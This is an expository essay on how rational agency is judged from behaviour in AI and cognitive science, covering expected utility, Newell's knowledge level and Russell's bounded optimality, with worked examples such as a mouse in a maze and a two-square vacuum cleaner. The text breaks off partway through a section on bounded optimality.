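# How rational agency is identified from intelligent behaviour in AI and cognitive science

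## What it means to judge rational agency by behaviour

A rational agent is, roughly, something that acts in ways that serve its goals, given what it knows. Economists use the idea to model buyers and firms, psychologists use it to explain why human thought works as well as it does, and AI researchers use it to state what they are trying to build. None of them can observe goals or knowledge directly, so they mostly judge whether something is a rational agent by what it does. This practice rests on the behavioural criterion, which holds that what a system does, or would do, in its environment settles whether it is a rational agent. Definitions of the term vary more than the practice does. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, surveyed how "rational agent" is used in AI and found no unified definition.

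A hungry mouse stands at the entrance of a maze with four junctions. At each junction it can go left or right, and only one sequence of turns leads to a piece of cheese. The mouse takes the correct turn at all four and eats the cheese. We can describe what happened in three ways. First, the mouse succeeded in getting the cheese. Second, an observer could have predicted its route by assuming that it wanted the cheese and knew where the cheese was. Third, some process inside the mouse produced the turns. It may have used a mental map, remembered a string of turns, or followed the smell of the cheese.

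All three descriptions tend to be true of a mouse, so it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing. Only the first two are true of a wind-up toy that starts at the entrance, bounces off a few walls and comes to rest at the cheese. The toy reached the cheese, as the mouse did, and a process inside it, driven by a spring and gears, produced the movement. But crediting the toy with a goal and knowledge doesn't help an observer predict what it will do. If someone moves the cheese to another arm of the maze, the toy still rolls to the old spot. An observer could predict this from the spring and the angles of the walls, but not by assuming that the toy is trying to reach the cheese.

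A mouse's success is also different from its predictability. If someone drops a door across the last corridor a second before the mouse arrives, the mouse gets no food, even though the observer was right about what it wanted and knew. Two mice can also make the same four turns when one is following a smell and the other a memorised list.

Much of the disagreement about rational agency is over which of these descriptions matters. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, treated rationality as the rule an observer uses to predict an agent's behaviour from its knowledge and goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell treats it as doing well on a stated measure with the means available. Their critics, including the philosopher Ned Block, hold that it depends on the internal process that produces the behaviour.

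### From a single run to a policy

In a maze with four junctions and two onward paths at each, a toy that tossed a coin at every junction and never turned back would reach the cheese one time in sixteen. One success is therefore weak evidence of rational agency. It doesn't show what the system would have done if the cheese had been elsewhere, the corridor had been blocked, or a cat had been waiting at the second junction.

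A system's policy is the complete rule that determines what it does next from what it has observed. Russell calls this the agent function. The mouse and the wind-up toy traced the same path once, but their policies are very different. Any version of the behavioural criterion worth defending is about policies, which is why its definition should include the words "or would do". Experimenters never observe a whole policy, so they infer it from some runs under conditions they happened to choose.

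### Goals as numbers

To check whether actions serve a goal, we first need to write the goal down. Researchers usually do this with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent wants more. When the numbers score single steps (for example, a point for each crumb and a small deduction for each second in the maze), AI researchers call it a reward function.

Agents seldom know for certain what an action will lead to, so the theory weights each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an act A is the sum

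EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

over all possible outcomes o, where P(o | A) is the probability of the outcome if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility, has a simple case. A walker thinks that rain is 60 per cent likely and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which is worth 5. Leaving it at home means either getting wet, worth 0, or walking dry and unencumbered, worth 10.

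- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

A walker who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella. If carrying the umbrella is instead worth 4, getting wet 2, and walking free and dry 8, the order of preference is the same, but the walker leaves the umbrella at home, because taking it is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

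This makes it hard to infer goals from behaviour. Suppose a neighbour sees the walker set out without an umbrella. The walker may expect rain but not much mind it, as in the second set of numbers. Or the walker may have the first set of numbers and think that rain is less likely than not, which would also explain the choice, because 10 × (1 − p) is greater than 5 whenever the probability of rain, p, is below one half.

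Observing more choices narrows the possible explanations of a person's behaviour. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on a person's preferences among gambles with known odds: she can compare any two gambles, her preferences are not circular, and two more technical requirements hold. If she meets these conditions, her preferences follow the expected value of a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit. Theorists still dispute what this function describes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility. Some think it measures something real, such as the strength of a desire. Others, including many economists, treat it only as a convenient way to represent preferences. The second view suits the behavioural criterion well because it leaves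 no hidden quantity for an observer to get wrong.

### Acting well on bad beliefs

The umbrella calculation takes the walker's 60 per cent as given. It concerns instrumental rationality, which means choosing actions that serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. Epistemic rationality concerns whether those beliefs are themselves reasonable.

An action can cohere with an agent's goals and beliefs and still turn out badly. *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink tonic mixed with petrol, because she believes the petrol is gin. Someone who judges her action by its result will call it a failure, even though it fits her goal and her belief. Whether she should have sniffed the bottle first is a question about her belief. Coherence does not require decent goals either. A madman who wants a nuclear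 war and presses the button that he knows will start one is also acting coherently.

Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, points out that crediting something with a belief or desire already involves expecting it to act rationally on that belief or desire. An observer therefore cannot fix the belief first and then check the action against it. If the woman empties the bottle down the drain, most onlookers would conclude that she noticed the smell, not that she still thinks it is gin, still wants a gin and tonic, and has acted irrationally.

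### What a system does and how it does it

The neuroscientist David Marr gave cognitive science its standard vocabulary for distinguishing behaviour from the process that produces it. Richard Cooper and David Peebles explain his three levels in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to solve it. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as neurons or silicon.

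Many algorithms can solve the same problem. Cooper and Peebles list three ways to choose the option with the highest expected value. A system can compute the expected values and compare them. It can use a shortcut and pick the option that would be best if the most likely outcome occurred. Or it can simulate a few possible outcomes and average their values.

In the umbrella example, with the first set of utilities (5, 0 and 10), full calculation and the shortcut both lead a walker to take the umbrella exactly when rain is more likely than not. A neighbour could watch one walker who calculates and another who uses the shortcut for years without seeing them differ, as long as their utilities stayed the same. With the second set (4, 2 and 8), the calculating walker takes the umbrella only when the chance of rain is above two thirds, while the other still takes it above one half. At 60 per cent,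 only the walker using the shortcut takes it. How much an observer can learn about the process from behaviour therefore depends a good deal on which situations they see.

Suppose the walker who imagines outcomes has the first set of utilities, imagines three days, each with a 60 per cent chance of rain, and leaves the umbrella if at least two of them are dry. That walker will take the umbrella on only about 65 per cent of such mornings. The walker could be maximising expected utility and sometimes slipping, or could be doing something else. To address such cases, cognitive scientists often use a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it shows on a particular test. Limits of time or memory, or a lack of interest, may keep performance below competence. For example, a mouse that has just eaten may ignore a maze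 it knows well. Conversely, the coin-tossing toy performs flawlessly one time in sixteen without having any competence.

The distinction between competence and performance is useful but a little risky, because if a theorist can attribute every failure to performance, no failure will count as evidence against the theory.

### Why much of AI chose acting rationally

AI researchers have had to decide which of these they were trying to produce. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *What Is AI?*, the opening section of their standard textbook, sort the answers by whether the researcher cares about thought or behaviour, and by whether the standard is human beings or an ideal of rationality.

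| | Like humans | Rationally |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Cognitive modelling: match the steps of human thought | "Laws of thought": draw correct inferences |
| **Acting** | The Turing test: pass for a person | The rational agent: achieve the best expected outcome |

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were trying to model human thinking when they built the General Problem Solver, an early program for solving puzzles. They cared less about whether it found correct solutions than about whether its reasoning steps matched those of human subjects in order and timing. Another approach, which aims for rational thinking instead of human thinking, descends from Aristotle's syllogisms.

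The Turing test belongs at the bottom left. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to work out who is who. The test judges only behaviour, but by a human standard. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, a player asked to add 34957 and 70764 takes about thirty seconds to answer 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. A machine built to get sums right would have answered 105721 at once, revealing that it was a machine. Turing also raised the objection that machines might do something that should count as thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. Passing would therefore be evidence that a machine thinks, but failing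 would not settle the question.

Russell and Norvig prefer to judge rationality by behaviour. They define a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome or, under uncertainty, the best expected outcome. They give two reasons for this preference. First, correct inference is only one of many mechanisms that can produce such behaviour. A person who touches a hot stove does better to recoil by reflex than to deliberate, so a definition that required reasoning would exclude some of the best actions available. Second, the standard is mathematically precise enough that an engineer can often derive a design that provably meets it, which is rarely possible when the target is human behaviour. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi add that behaviour is easier to observe than reasoning, and so easier to assess.

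These are good reasons for an engineer, but it is less clear how far they apply to an observer. In Russell and Norvig's scheme, the right action depends on an objective that people give the machine. The engineer knows the objective, having written it. An observer of a mouse, or of a machine whose training had unplanned effects, has to infer the objective from the same behaviour that is supposed to show how well the system pursues it.

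### Where the disputes lie

If observers may attribute any goal they like, they can describe anything as a rational agent. They could say that a wind-up toy had the goal of rolling exactly where it rolled and achieved it perfectly, and the same reasoning would make a falling stone a rational agent. Does the behavioural criterion rule anything out, and if so, on what basis?

A mouse that keeps ending up in the same dead end may want the cheese but be bad at mazes, or it may be good at mazes and like that dead end. An observer may be able to tell these apart by watching for long enough, or may have to assume something about mice beforehand. Even a mouse that runs straight to the cheese may do so because it expects cheese there or because it has always turned that way, and it takes a well-designed experiment to find out which. People also disagree about whether process matters in its own right,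 so that two systems with exactly the same policy but completely different internal workings might not both be rational agents.

The same questions become more pressing with slime mould and language models (AI systems that learn from large bodies of text). Biologists have studied how slime mould, which has no brain, trades speed against accuracy when it forages, and Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, asks whether it makes sense to apply decision theory to such an organism at all. For AI systems, Hahn holds that experiments can determine whether their outputs contradict one another or whether the options they propose maximise expected utility, but that whether anyone should credit them with reasoning or decision-making is largely a conceptual issue. A strict defender of the behavioural criterion would have to say that enough experiments of the right kind settle both kinds of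 question.

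## Newell: rationality as the rule by which an observer predicts an agent

In *The Knowledge Level*, the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Allen Newell (1980) defined a system's knowledge as whatever an observer must credit it with to predict its behaviour as that of a rational agent. The definition rests on an idea that Chater observed decades later, that ascribing beliefs to an agent already involves expecting it to act rationally.

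### Knowledge and its representation

AI researchers at the time used "representation" fairly exactly, to mean the data structures in a program and the operations that read and change them. They used "knowledge" more loosely, for whatever a representation had. Newell thought this had led the field to treat representation as slightly magical, and gave the mutilated chessboard as an example. Someone removes two diagonally opposite corner squares from a chessboard and asks whether dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. A program that represents the task as all the possible ways of laying dominoes faces a hopeless search. A program that represents it as a count of black and white squares has almost nothing left to do. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and since every domino covers one of each, the dominoes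 can't cover the board.

Many researchers concluded that the real intelligence lay in finding the right representation, although nobody could say how a program might do it. But a survey of people working on knowledge representation, which drew about eighty replies, found no consensus on any substantive question.

Newell's remedy was to describe what a system knows separately from how it stores and processes that knowledge. Computer scientists already described a single machine at several levels. An electrical engineer sees voltages, a logic designer sees bits, and a programmer sees symbols. Each level has its own medium (what the system processes) and its own laws of behaviour, and people can usually work at one level without thinking about those below. Newell proposed another level above the programmer's symbol level and called it the knowledge level.

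A system at this level is an agent, and there is very little to it. It has a body with which it can act, some goals, and some knowledge. There is no limit on how much it can know, and no format in which it holds what it knows. The medium is knowledge, and the law of behaviour is the principle of rationality:

*If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.*

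The principle doesn't specify any mechanism. Newell compared it to Fermat's principle in optics, which predicts that a light ray will take the quickest path, without describing what happens to the light at each point. Unlike Fermat's principle, Newell's has no notion of a best action. It only connects actions to goals through knowledge. Newell used "knowledge" for what philosophers would call belief, so the knowledge may be false, and the woman who mistakes petrol for gin obeys the principle when she drinks it.

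Newell then defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent such that the agent's behaviour follows from it by the principle of rationality. He admitted that this might seem a "reverse, even perverse" way to define knowledge, and drew a diagram of an observer and an agent to show how it works.

### The observer and the agent

Suppose that the agent is the mouse in the maze.

1. The observer credits the mouse with some knowledge, K (the cheese is at the end of the left-hand corridor), and a goal, G (eating the cheese). The observer can see the maze and the moves open to the mouse directly.
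2. The observer applies the principle of rationality to K and G, and predicts that the mouse will turn left.
3. What the mouse really has is some mechanism, S, that produces its movements. For Newell this was a symbol system, meaning data structures and the processes that work on them. The ascription is correct if the mouse behaves as if it had K and G.
4. The observer is an agent too, with knowledge K′. This includes K, G and the fact that they belong to the mouse. But what the observer really has is another mechanism, S′, which calculates what something with K and G would do.

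Newell argued that nothing physical in the diagram could be the knowledge, because a finite structure cannot hold everything that a capable agent might act on. A chess position is finite, but a player who wants to win could use any number of facts about it, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or whether it could if the bishop moved or the rook were gone. An observer who doesn't know how the player thinks cannot say in advance where the list of facts stops. The full knowledge would fill an infinite table, so the player has to generate the entries as they become relevant.

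The third step commits Newell to the view that an ascription is correct when the agent behaves as if it were true. As long as the behaviour matches, no other fact about S could show that the observer was wrong. In this respect Newell's theory is a version of the behavioural criterion, even though he spent most of his career studying mechanisms.

Observers can predict an agent this way without any theory of S because K is about the world, which they can also observe. They put themselves in the agent's place, adopt its goals, and work out what they would do, but describe the action instead of carrying it out. People do this every day. For example, someone waiting in a restaurant is puzzled when a friend doesn't arrive, because the friend knows where it is and said she would come.

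### Is the definition circular?

The observer works out what the agent knows by assuming that it is rational, and then finds that its behaviour is rational given that knowledge. In *The Knowledge Level*, a review of the theory's problems, Basden (2001) quotes the computer scientist Brian Gaines's complaint that Newell's notions of rationality, goals and knowledge are "circularly derivable from one another".

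The reasoning is circular, and Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, openly described it as using the principle of rationality in reverse. In his example, an agent called Garfield walks to the refrigerator, takes out a lasagna, a meat loaf and a carton of milk, and consumes all three. His behaviour is rational if he is hungry and knows that everything in the refrigerator is food. It is also rational if he wants to be as heavy as possible, or if he believes that the refrigerator will explode unless he empties it. Each explanation fits because the observer chose it to fit. For the same reason, the observer never needs to ascribe contradictory knowledge or conflicting goals, even if Garfield has them, because he has resolved any conflict by the time he acts.

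A perfect fit with past behaviour is therefore no evidence that a system is rational. The ascription becomes informative when the observer keeps it fixed and uses it to predict behaviour in a new situation. A hungry Garfield should cross the room to eat a plate of lasagna, while a Garfield who is only afraid of an explosion has no reason to. To distinguish hunger from the wish to be heavy, the observer could give him a large meal before offering the lasagna.

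Newell thought this works because goals are fairly stable and the observer can examine the agent's surroundings independently. Both conditions matter because the principle alone doesn't stop an observer from inventing a new goal after every surprise. Dietterich says nobody takes the exploding refrigerator seriously because it conflicts with what observers already know about the world. That is sensible, but it means some of the evidence for what Garfield knows comes from the observer's own beliefs rather than from anything Garfield did.

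Newell did mean the theory to exclude some things. He called the existence of the knowledge level a scientific hypothesis that could be "dead wrong", and he pointed out that a system that can be described at one level can't always be described at the next level up. For example, not every electronic circuit can be described in terms of bits. Presumably many systems that run on symbols also have no useful description in terms of goals and knowledge.

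### Narrowing down the prediction

Even a correct ascription often leaves several actions open. Suppose that a commuter has five options and knows the following about them.

| Option | At work by nine | Costs nothing | Stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | no | yes | no |
| Cycle | yes | yes | no |
| Bus | yes | no | yes |
| Taxi | yes | no | yes |
| Stay at home | no | yes | yes |

If the commuter's only goal is to be at work by nine, three of the options lead to it. Newell therefore took "selecting" an action to mean placing it in a set of candidates, and added an auxiliary principle, the equipotence of acceptable actions. All actions that the agent knows will lead to a given goal are equally acceptable, so they all go into the set, which here is {cycle, bus, taxi}. The observer can rule out walking and staying at home, but can't predict which of the three the commuter will choose. A taxi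 costs more than a bus, but this makes no difference unless the commuter has the goal of saving money.

Suppose the commuter also wants to spend nothing. The set of actions for that goal is {walk, cycle, stay at home}. Under a second auxiliary principle, the preference for joint goal satisfaction, an agent would rather achieve both of two goals than only one, so the observer keeps only the actions that appear in both sets. Cycling is the only one, so the observer predicts that the commuter will cycle.

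The prediction depends on what the commuter knows, and the commuter may be wrong about what is possible. If the bicycle has a flat tyre and the commuter hasn't noticed, the commuter still chooses to cycle. An observer who has seen the tyre should predict that the commuter will walk to the bicycle shed and then change plans.

Then it starts to rain, and the commuter also wants to stay dry. No option achieves all three goals. In such cases, Newell allowed the observer to add preferences among goals. If the commuter would rather pay than be wet or late, the bus and the taxi remain, and a general goal of keeping costs down leads the commuter to take the bus. For uncertain outcomes, Newell was willing to use expected values and other tools of decision theory.

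He denied, however, that such additions would ever produce a principle that always determines what an agent does. A complete utility function over all possible situations would do so, but he thought using one meant giving up on deriving actions from goals and knowledge, because it specifies the choices in advance.

### The lady or the tiger

Newell illustrated the gap with a short story by Frank Stockton. A king catches his daughter's lover and sends him into an arena with two identical doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a beautiful lady, whom he will marry if he opens her door. The princess learns which door is which, and that the lady is her chief rival. She nods slightly towards one of the doors, and her lover goes straight to it. Stockton ends the story by asking which door she chose.

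The princess wants her lover to live, and she doesn't want to lose him to her rival. Each door satisfies one goal and defeats the other, so no action serves both. More information would not help, because she already knows everything relevant. An observer who knew all her goals and all her knowledge could not predict which way she would nod. Newell commented that the dilemma "belongs to the princess, not to the scientist". She did decide, but a description at the knowledge level need not include whatever in her produced the decision.

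Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete. He meant that it fails for whole ranges of behaviour, and that to predict them, scientists have to study the symbol level, where the processing happens.

Basden finds this unsatisfactory. The theory doesn't specify how much detail about processing an observer must add, and if the observer ever has to add all of it, the knowledge level is redundant. Basden also points out that lower levels have similar gaps. When a program releases memory too early and other software overwrites it, a variable seems to change at random, and a programmer who thinks only about symbols can't explain why. Basden would prefer reasonable expectations to exact predictions. We should expect the lady if we know that the princess is generous, and the tiger if we know that she is jealous.

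This last suggestion seems right, but it departs less from Newell than it seems to. Someone who calls the princess jealous is saying which goal she puts first, and Newell had already allowed for preferences among goals. His point was that an agent might not have a settled preference until the moment of choosing. Using the principle in reverse would hide this, because once the tiger has appeared, an observer can say that the princess always minded her rival more than she valued her lover's life, and her behaviour will look rational.

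### Knowing what follows from what one knows

On this theory, an agent that uses all its knowledge to pursue its goals must also be able to use whatever follows from that knowledge. Newell accepted that, at the knowledge level, an agent knows everything that can be inferred from the sentences we say it knows. But someone who learns the axioms of geometry does not thereby know all the theorems. Philosophers had considered similar accounts of knowledge many times and rejected them because counterexamples were so easy to find.

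Newell replied that the knowledge level is an approximation, and often a poor one. It is not useful for predicting whether someone will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, or what they will work out from a new set of axioms in a few minutes. It works well for predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of figures.

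He conceded that calling something an approximation can be a way to avoid any objection. He replied that AI also had a theory of the symbol level, which describes how agents search through possibilities and retrieve what they have stored, and that this second theory can explain the failures of the first. This defence is reasonable if the second theory predicts where the failures will occur, but a theorist who brings it in only after a failure is making the same excuse as one who attributes every mistake to performance and none to competence.

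In daily life, people mix the two levels without much difficulty. They expect their friends to act on what they know, but also to forget things, miss remote implications and think less clearly under stress. Newell thought such mixed models were untidy but often better than pure ones.

The approximation does leave out some important things, though. Basden, drawing on the psychologist John Anderson, notes that a novice who has just learned the rules of chess has the same logical consequences available as a grandmaster, so at the knowledge level both know equally well how to win. To describe the difference between them, an observer has to talk about processing, even though most people would say that the grandmaster knows more.

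### A measure of intelligence

In *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989) proposed that a system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system. They wanted to judge how close their program Soar had come to general intelligence, but had no theory to justify a list of the abilities that a generally intelligent system should have. Under their definition, a perfectly intelligent system would apply everything it knows to every goal it has. No physical system can do this over a wide range of goals and a large body of knowledge, because its time and memory are limited.

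They distinguished intelligence from generality, which is the range of goals a system can have, knowledge it can acquire and use, and ways it can interact with its environment. Intelligence is how well the system uses its knowledge within that range. On this definition, a program that plays flawless noughts and crosses and does nothing else could be perfectly intelligent, with almost no generality. A doctor who misses a diagnosis shows a lack of intelligence if they have read about the disease and fail to think of it, but not if nobody has discovered the disease yet.

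These two doctors are hard to tell apart. To measure how well a system uses its knowledge, we need to establish what it knows independently of how well it acts. If we infer its knowledge from its ordinary behaviour, knowledge it never uses will look the same as knowledge it doesn't have, and every system will appear perfectly intelligent. Newell's address contains a solution. When researchers say that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions, they mean that the program couldn't produce the right move with its present procedures and data, however much processing it did.

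Dietterich made this into a definition. We find out what a system knows by giving it unlimited computing resources before it acts, then ascribing knowledge to it from what it does. Nobody can carry out this test literally, so in practice a researcher inspects the program to see whether more resources would change its choices. A stricter behaviourist could give the system extra time and see whether it improves, but this would show only a lower limit on what it knows. Knowledge in this definition still depends on what a system would do, but finding out what it would do will often require looking inside it.

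### Learning that adds no knowledge

Dietterich used the definition to ask what it means for a program to learn. The natural answer is that the program comes to know more, so its knowledge-level description changes. He found that some well-known learning programs do not learn in this sense.

One of them decides whether one object can safely be stacked on another. It starts with a general theory from which it can prove the answer for any two objects, but only slowly. It then studies an example in which one object has a volume of 3 and a density of 2, and the other has a volume of 5 and a density of 4. It proves that the first can safely go on the second, and extracts from the proof the rule that an object is safe to stack on another if its volume times its density is less than the other's. It then answers much faster, but with unlimited time it would have given the same answers before studying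 the example, so nothing has changed at the knowledge level. Dietterich called this symbol-level learning.

By contrast, a simple database does learn when it receives a new fact. Given that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it can infer that Socrates is mortal, but it can't infer anything about Homer until someone adds that Homer is a man.

The assumption of unlimited time is the main reason for the odd conclusion that a program which improves with practice has learned nothing, while a database that stores a sentence has. Real agents have deadlines, and a program that finds the answer before the pile of boxes falls over behaves differently from one that finds it afterwards. Under the definition of intelligence that Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird proposed, a program that gets faster becomes more intelligent without becoming more knowledgeable, because it makes better use of the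 knowledge it already has. According to Dietterich, Soar's own learning method, which stores the results of earlier problem-solving as new rules, by itself makes the system faster without adding to its knowledge.

He also found a more serious problem for the theory. ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan, learns to classify objects from examples. When its first example is a small red square labelled "pretty", it classifies everything as pretty. After a second example, a large black square labelled "ugly", it classifies red things as pretty and black things as ugly. It has clearly acquired knowledge, but an observer could not have used the principle of rationality to predict what it would learn. The two examples differ in size as well as colour, and nothing in ID3's goals or previous knowledge favoured one over the other. To predict ID3, an observer has to know that it builds the smallest decision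 tree that fits its examples, and even then the choice of colour over size is arbitrary.

Newell's principle of rationality covers only what follows from what an agent already knows, but any system that generalises from examples has to go beyond what it has been told. This is a large gap, because most successful machine learning since then has worked this way. An observer can still describe such a system at the knowledge level before and after it learns, but needs another theory to explain how it changed. Dietterich thought a theory of plausible reasoning or the study of which methods work in which environments might supply one.

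Whether a change in a machine counts as new knowledge or only as greater speed also depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the system, and so on which outputs the observer watches. The program LEX solved integration problems in calculus and learned which methods to try first. As a whole, it only became faster, because it could already solve every solvable problem given enough time. But the part that recommended methods gained knowledge, because it could make no recommendations before training and could make them afterwards.

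### Later reactions

In *Representation and Rationality*, an Oxford thesis written soon after the address, Kirsh (1983) argued that the knowledge we ascribe to a system can be as real as anything in science. But Kirsh doubted that the method would work for everything minds do. A well-defined task, such as seeing or coordinating muscles, limits what a system could need to know, and researchers can work out much of it from the task alone. When people deliberate about what to do, almost anything might be relevant. Ascriptions of knowledge are therefore least secure for open-ended decision-making, which is what people most often have in mind when they call someone rational.

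The address became Newell's most cited paper. Basden (2001) counted 328 citations by that May, most of them more than a decade after publication, but found that people had mostly used the idea without examining it. Newell had noticed this too, remarking in the posthumous *Reflections on the knowledge level* (1993) that no one had "even been intrigued with" the proposition that the knowledge level was not an invention (quoted in Basden 2001). He had insisted from the start that the level exists as much as anything does, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose theory he thought was otherwise very close to his own, made it depend on the observer.

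## Russell: rationality as doing well on a stated measure

Newell's observer has to credit an agent with goals and knowledge before calling it rational, but Stuart Russell's approach starts with fewer assumptions. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) treats an agent as any physical thing that we choose to describe by what it perceives and does. The agent's behaviour matters first, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all".

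This left room for researchers such as the robot builder Rodney Brooks, who held that machines could do the right thing without planning or reasoning. It also meant that a designer should include planning and reasoning only if they help the machine find the right thing to do.

Russell judges an agent by a performance measure, an external standard for scoring its results, rather than by the agent's own goals. An agent is rational if it does as well on this measure as its circumstances allow. Most of the effort in making this definition precise goes into specifying those circumstances.

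### A vacuum cleaner with two squares

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, uses the example of a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The cleaner senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. A simple policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

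Suppose both squares are clean, no new dirt arrives, and the cleaner runs for 1,000 steps. It spends every step moving between A and B. A second cleaner checks the other square once and then stops. A third can also empty its bag onto the floor, and it spends its time dumping dirt and sucking it up again. The table shows how all three score on measures that a designer might choose, taken from University of Maryland course slides and *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a reader's notes on the chapter.

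| Measure | Shuttles | Looks once and stops | Dumps and cleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per clean square per step | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| The same, minus one point per move | 1,000 | 1,999 | 1,500 |
| One point per square cleaned up | 0 | 0 | 500 |

No agent could outscore the shuttling cleaner on the first measure, but the same behaviour earns it about half of the achievable score on the second. The last row shows why designers do better to reward the clean floor they want than the activity they expect to produce it.

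According to *FAIKR Intelligent Agents*, a set of lecture notes that follows the textbook, rationality depends on the measure, the agent's prior knowledge, the actions open to it, and what it has perceived so far. On the second measure, a cleaner that never moved would have scored 2,000, one point more than the cleaner that went to look, but only by luck. Looking loses one point, and finding and removing dirt on the other square at the start of the run gains 999. A cleaner that can see only its own square should therefore look unless the chance of dirt is below about one in a thousand. If it had been built to know that B is always clean, or had a camera that showed both squares, going to look would waste a point. A cleaner with jammed wheels that sits on A next to a filthy B is still rational, because it cannot reach B.

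### Functions, programs and machines

Given enough time, an observer could write out the cleaner's policy, or agent function, as a table with a row for every sequence of percepts. With four possible percepts at each step, the table has about 1.4 million rows after ten steps. The agent program that produces this behaviour can be very short, and the shuttling cleaner's is three lines long. The architecture is the machine that runs the program and connects it to the sensors and motors.

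Programs with the same table can still differ internally. One problem in aimacode's *Artificial Intelligence AIMA Exercises*, a collection for the textbook, is whether a cleaner penalized for each move needs internal memory. It does, because a clean square A looks the same before and after the cleaner has checked B. But Russell's framework doesn't assess that memory any further, because two programs that produce the same table on the same machine get the same score.

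One program can also produce different tables on different machines. The agent function covers what the agent does at every moment, including while it is still calculating. On a slow enough processor, the cleaner might stand over each patch of dirt for three steps before sucking it up. For any given machine, there are therefore policies that no program can carry out in time. Russell and Subramanian call the remaining policies feasible. Feasibility is stricter than computability, which only requires a program to produce the right answer eventually.

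To score a policy f, they apply a utility function U to the whole history that f brings about in an environment E. If the agent might face several environments, they average the scores, weighting each environment by its probability:

V(f) = Σ p(E) × U(history of f in E)

The designer supplies both the utilities U and the probabilities p, and the agent need not contain either. The formula resembles the expected utility calculation of the walker with the umbrella, but that calculation used the walker's own desires and beliefs.

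### From perfect rationality to the best program

Russell and Subramanian considered four versions of doing as well as possible. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, Russell discussed the choice among them in 1997 and again in 2016, when he still preferred bounded optimality.

An agent is perfectly rational if its policy has the highest value of V among all policies, including those its machine cannot run. Choosing an action requires computation, which takes time, so no real agent is perfectly rational except in trivial environments.

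A calculatively rational agent eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end has this property, but it may take 10^50 times too long to move. An essay published by Edge, an online magazine, gives a more urgent example of someone who takes more than a few seconds to work out that they should pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car.

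Russell and Subramanian trace calculative rationality in AI to Newell's principle of rationality, which they say John McCarthy had proposed earlier. The exhaustive chess program shows how far calculative rationality is from Russell's standard. The program counts as knowing how to play perfectly under Dietterich's test, which assumes unlimited computing resources, but judged on its results, it is one of the worst players in the tournament.

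The obvious remedy, proposed by the statistician I. J. Good, is to maximise expected utility while counting the time and effort of deliberation against it. Russell and Subramanian call this metalevel rationality. A chess player does something similar when she spends two seconds on an obvious recapture and twenty minutes on a sacrifice. But deciding how long to think also takes thought, and working out the best use of the time is often harder than choosing the move. A further process to manage that decision would also take time, and so on. Programmers avoid this problem by using rough rules, such as a limit on how many moves ahead the program looks. These work well, but the theory gives no reason to choose one rule over another.

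Bounded optimality avoids the regress by changing what the designer optimises. Designers don't choose an agent's individual actions or thoughts. They write its program, and so they can ask which program would do best overall, with whatever amount of thinking it happens to do:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, **E** is the set of environments with their probabilities, and "argmax" means the program with the highest value. Since the set of programs is finite, at least one must have the highest value, so the standard can always be met in principle. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results at chess under tournament rules against a given population of grandmasters, although nobody knows which. In *Defining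 Intelligence*, a later conversation, Russell suggests starting with very restricted machines and environments, for which researchers can actually find the best program. Cognitive scientists have since applied a similar standard to people, calling it resource-rational analysis.

Someone who examined how a bounded-optimal agent works might be disappointed, because the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. Dennett drew this conclusion from the way a philosophy department picks its doctoral students, and Russell and Subramanian agree with it.

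### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that has three procedures for choosing an action. A procedure's quality is the expected utility of the action it recommends.

| Procedure | Running time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

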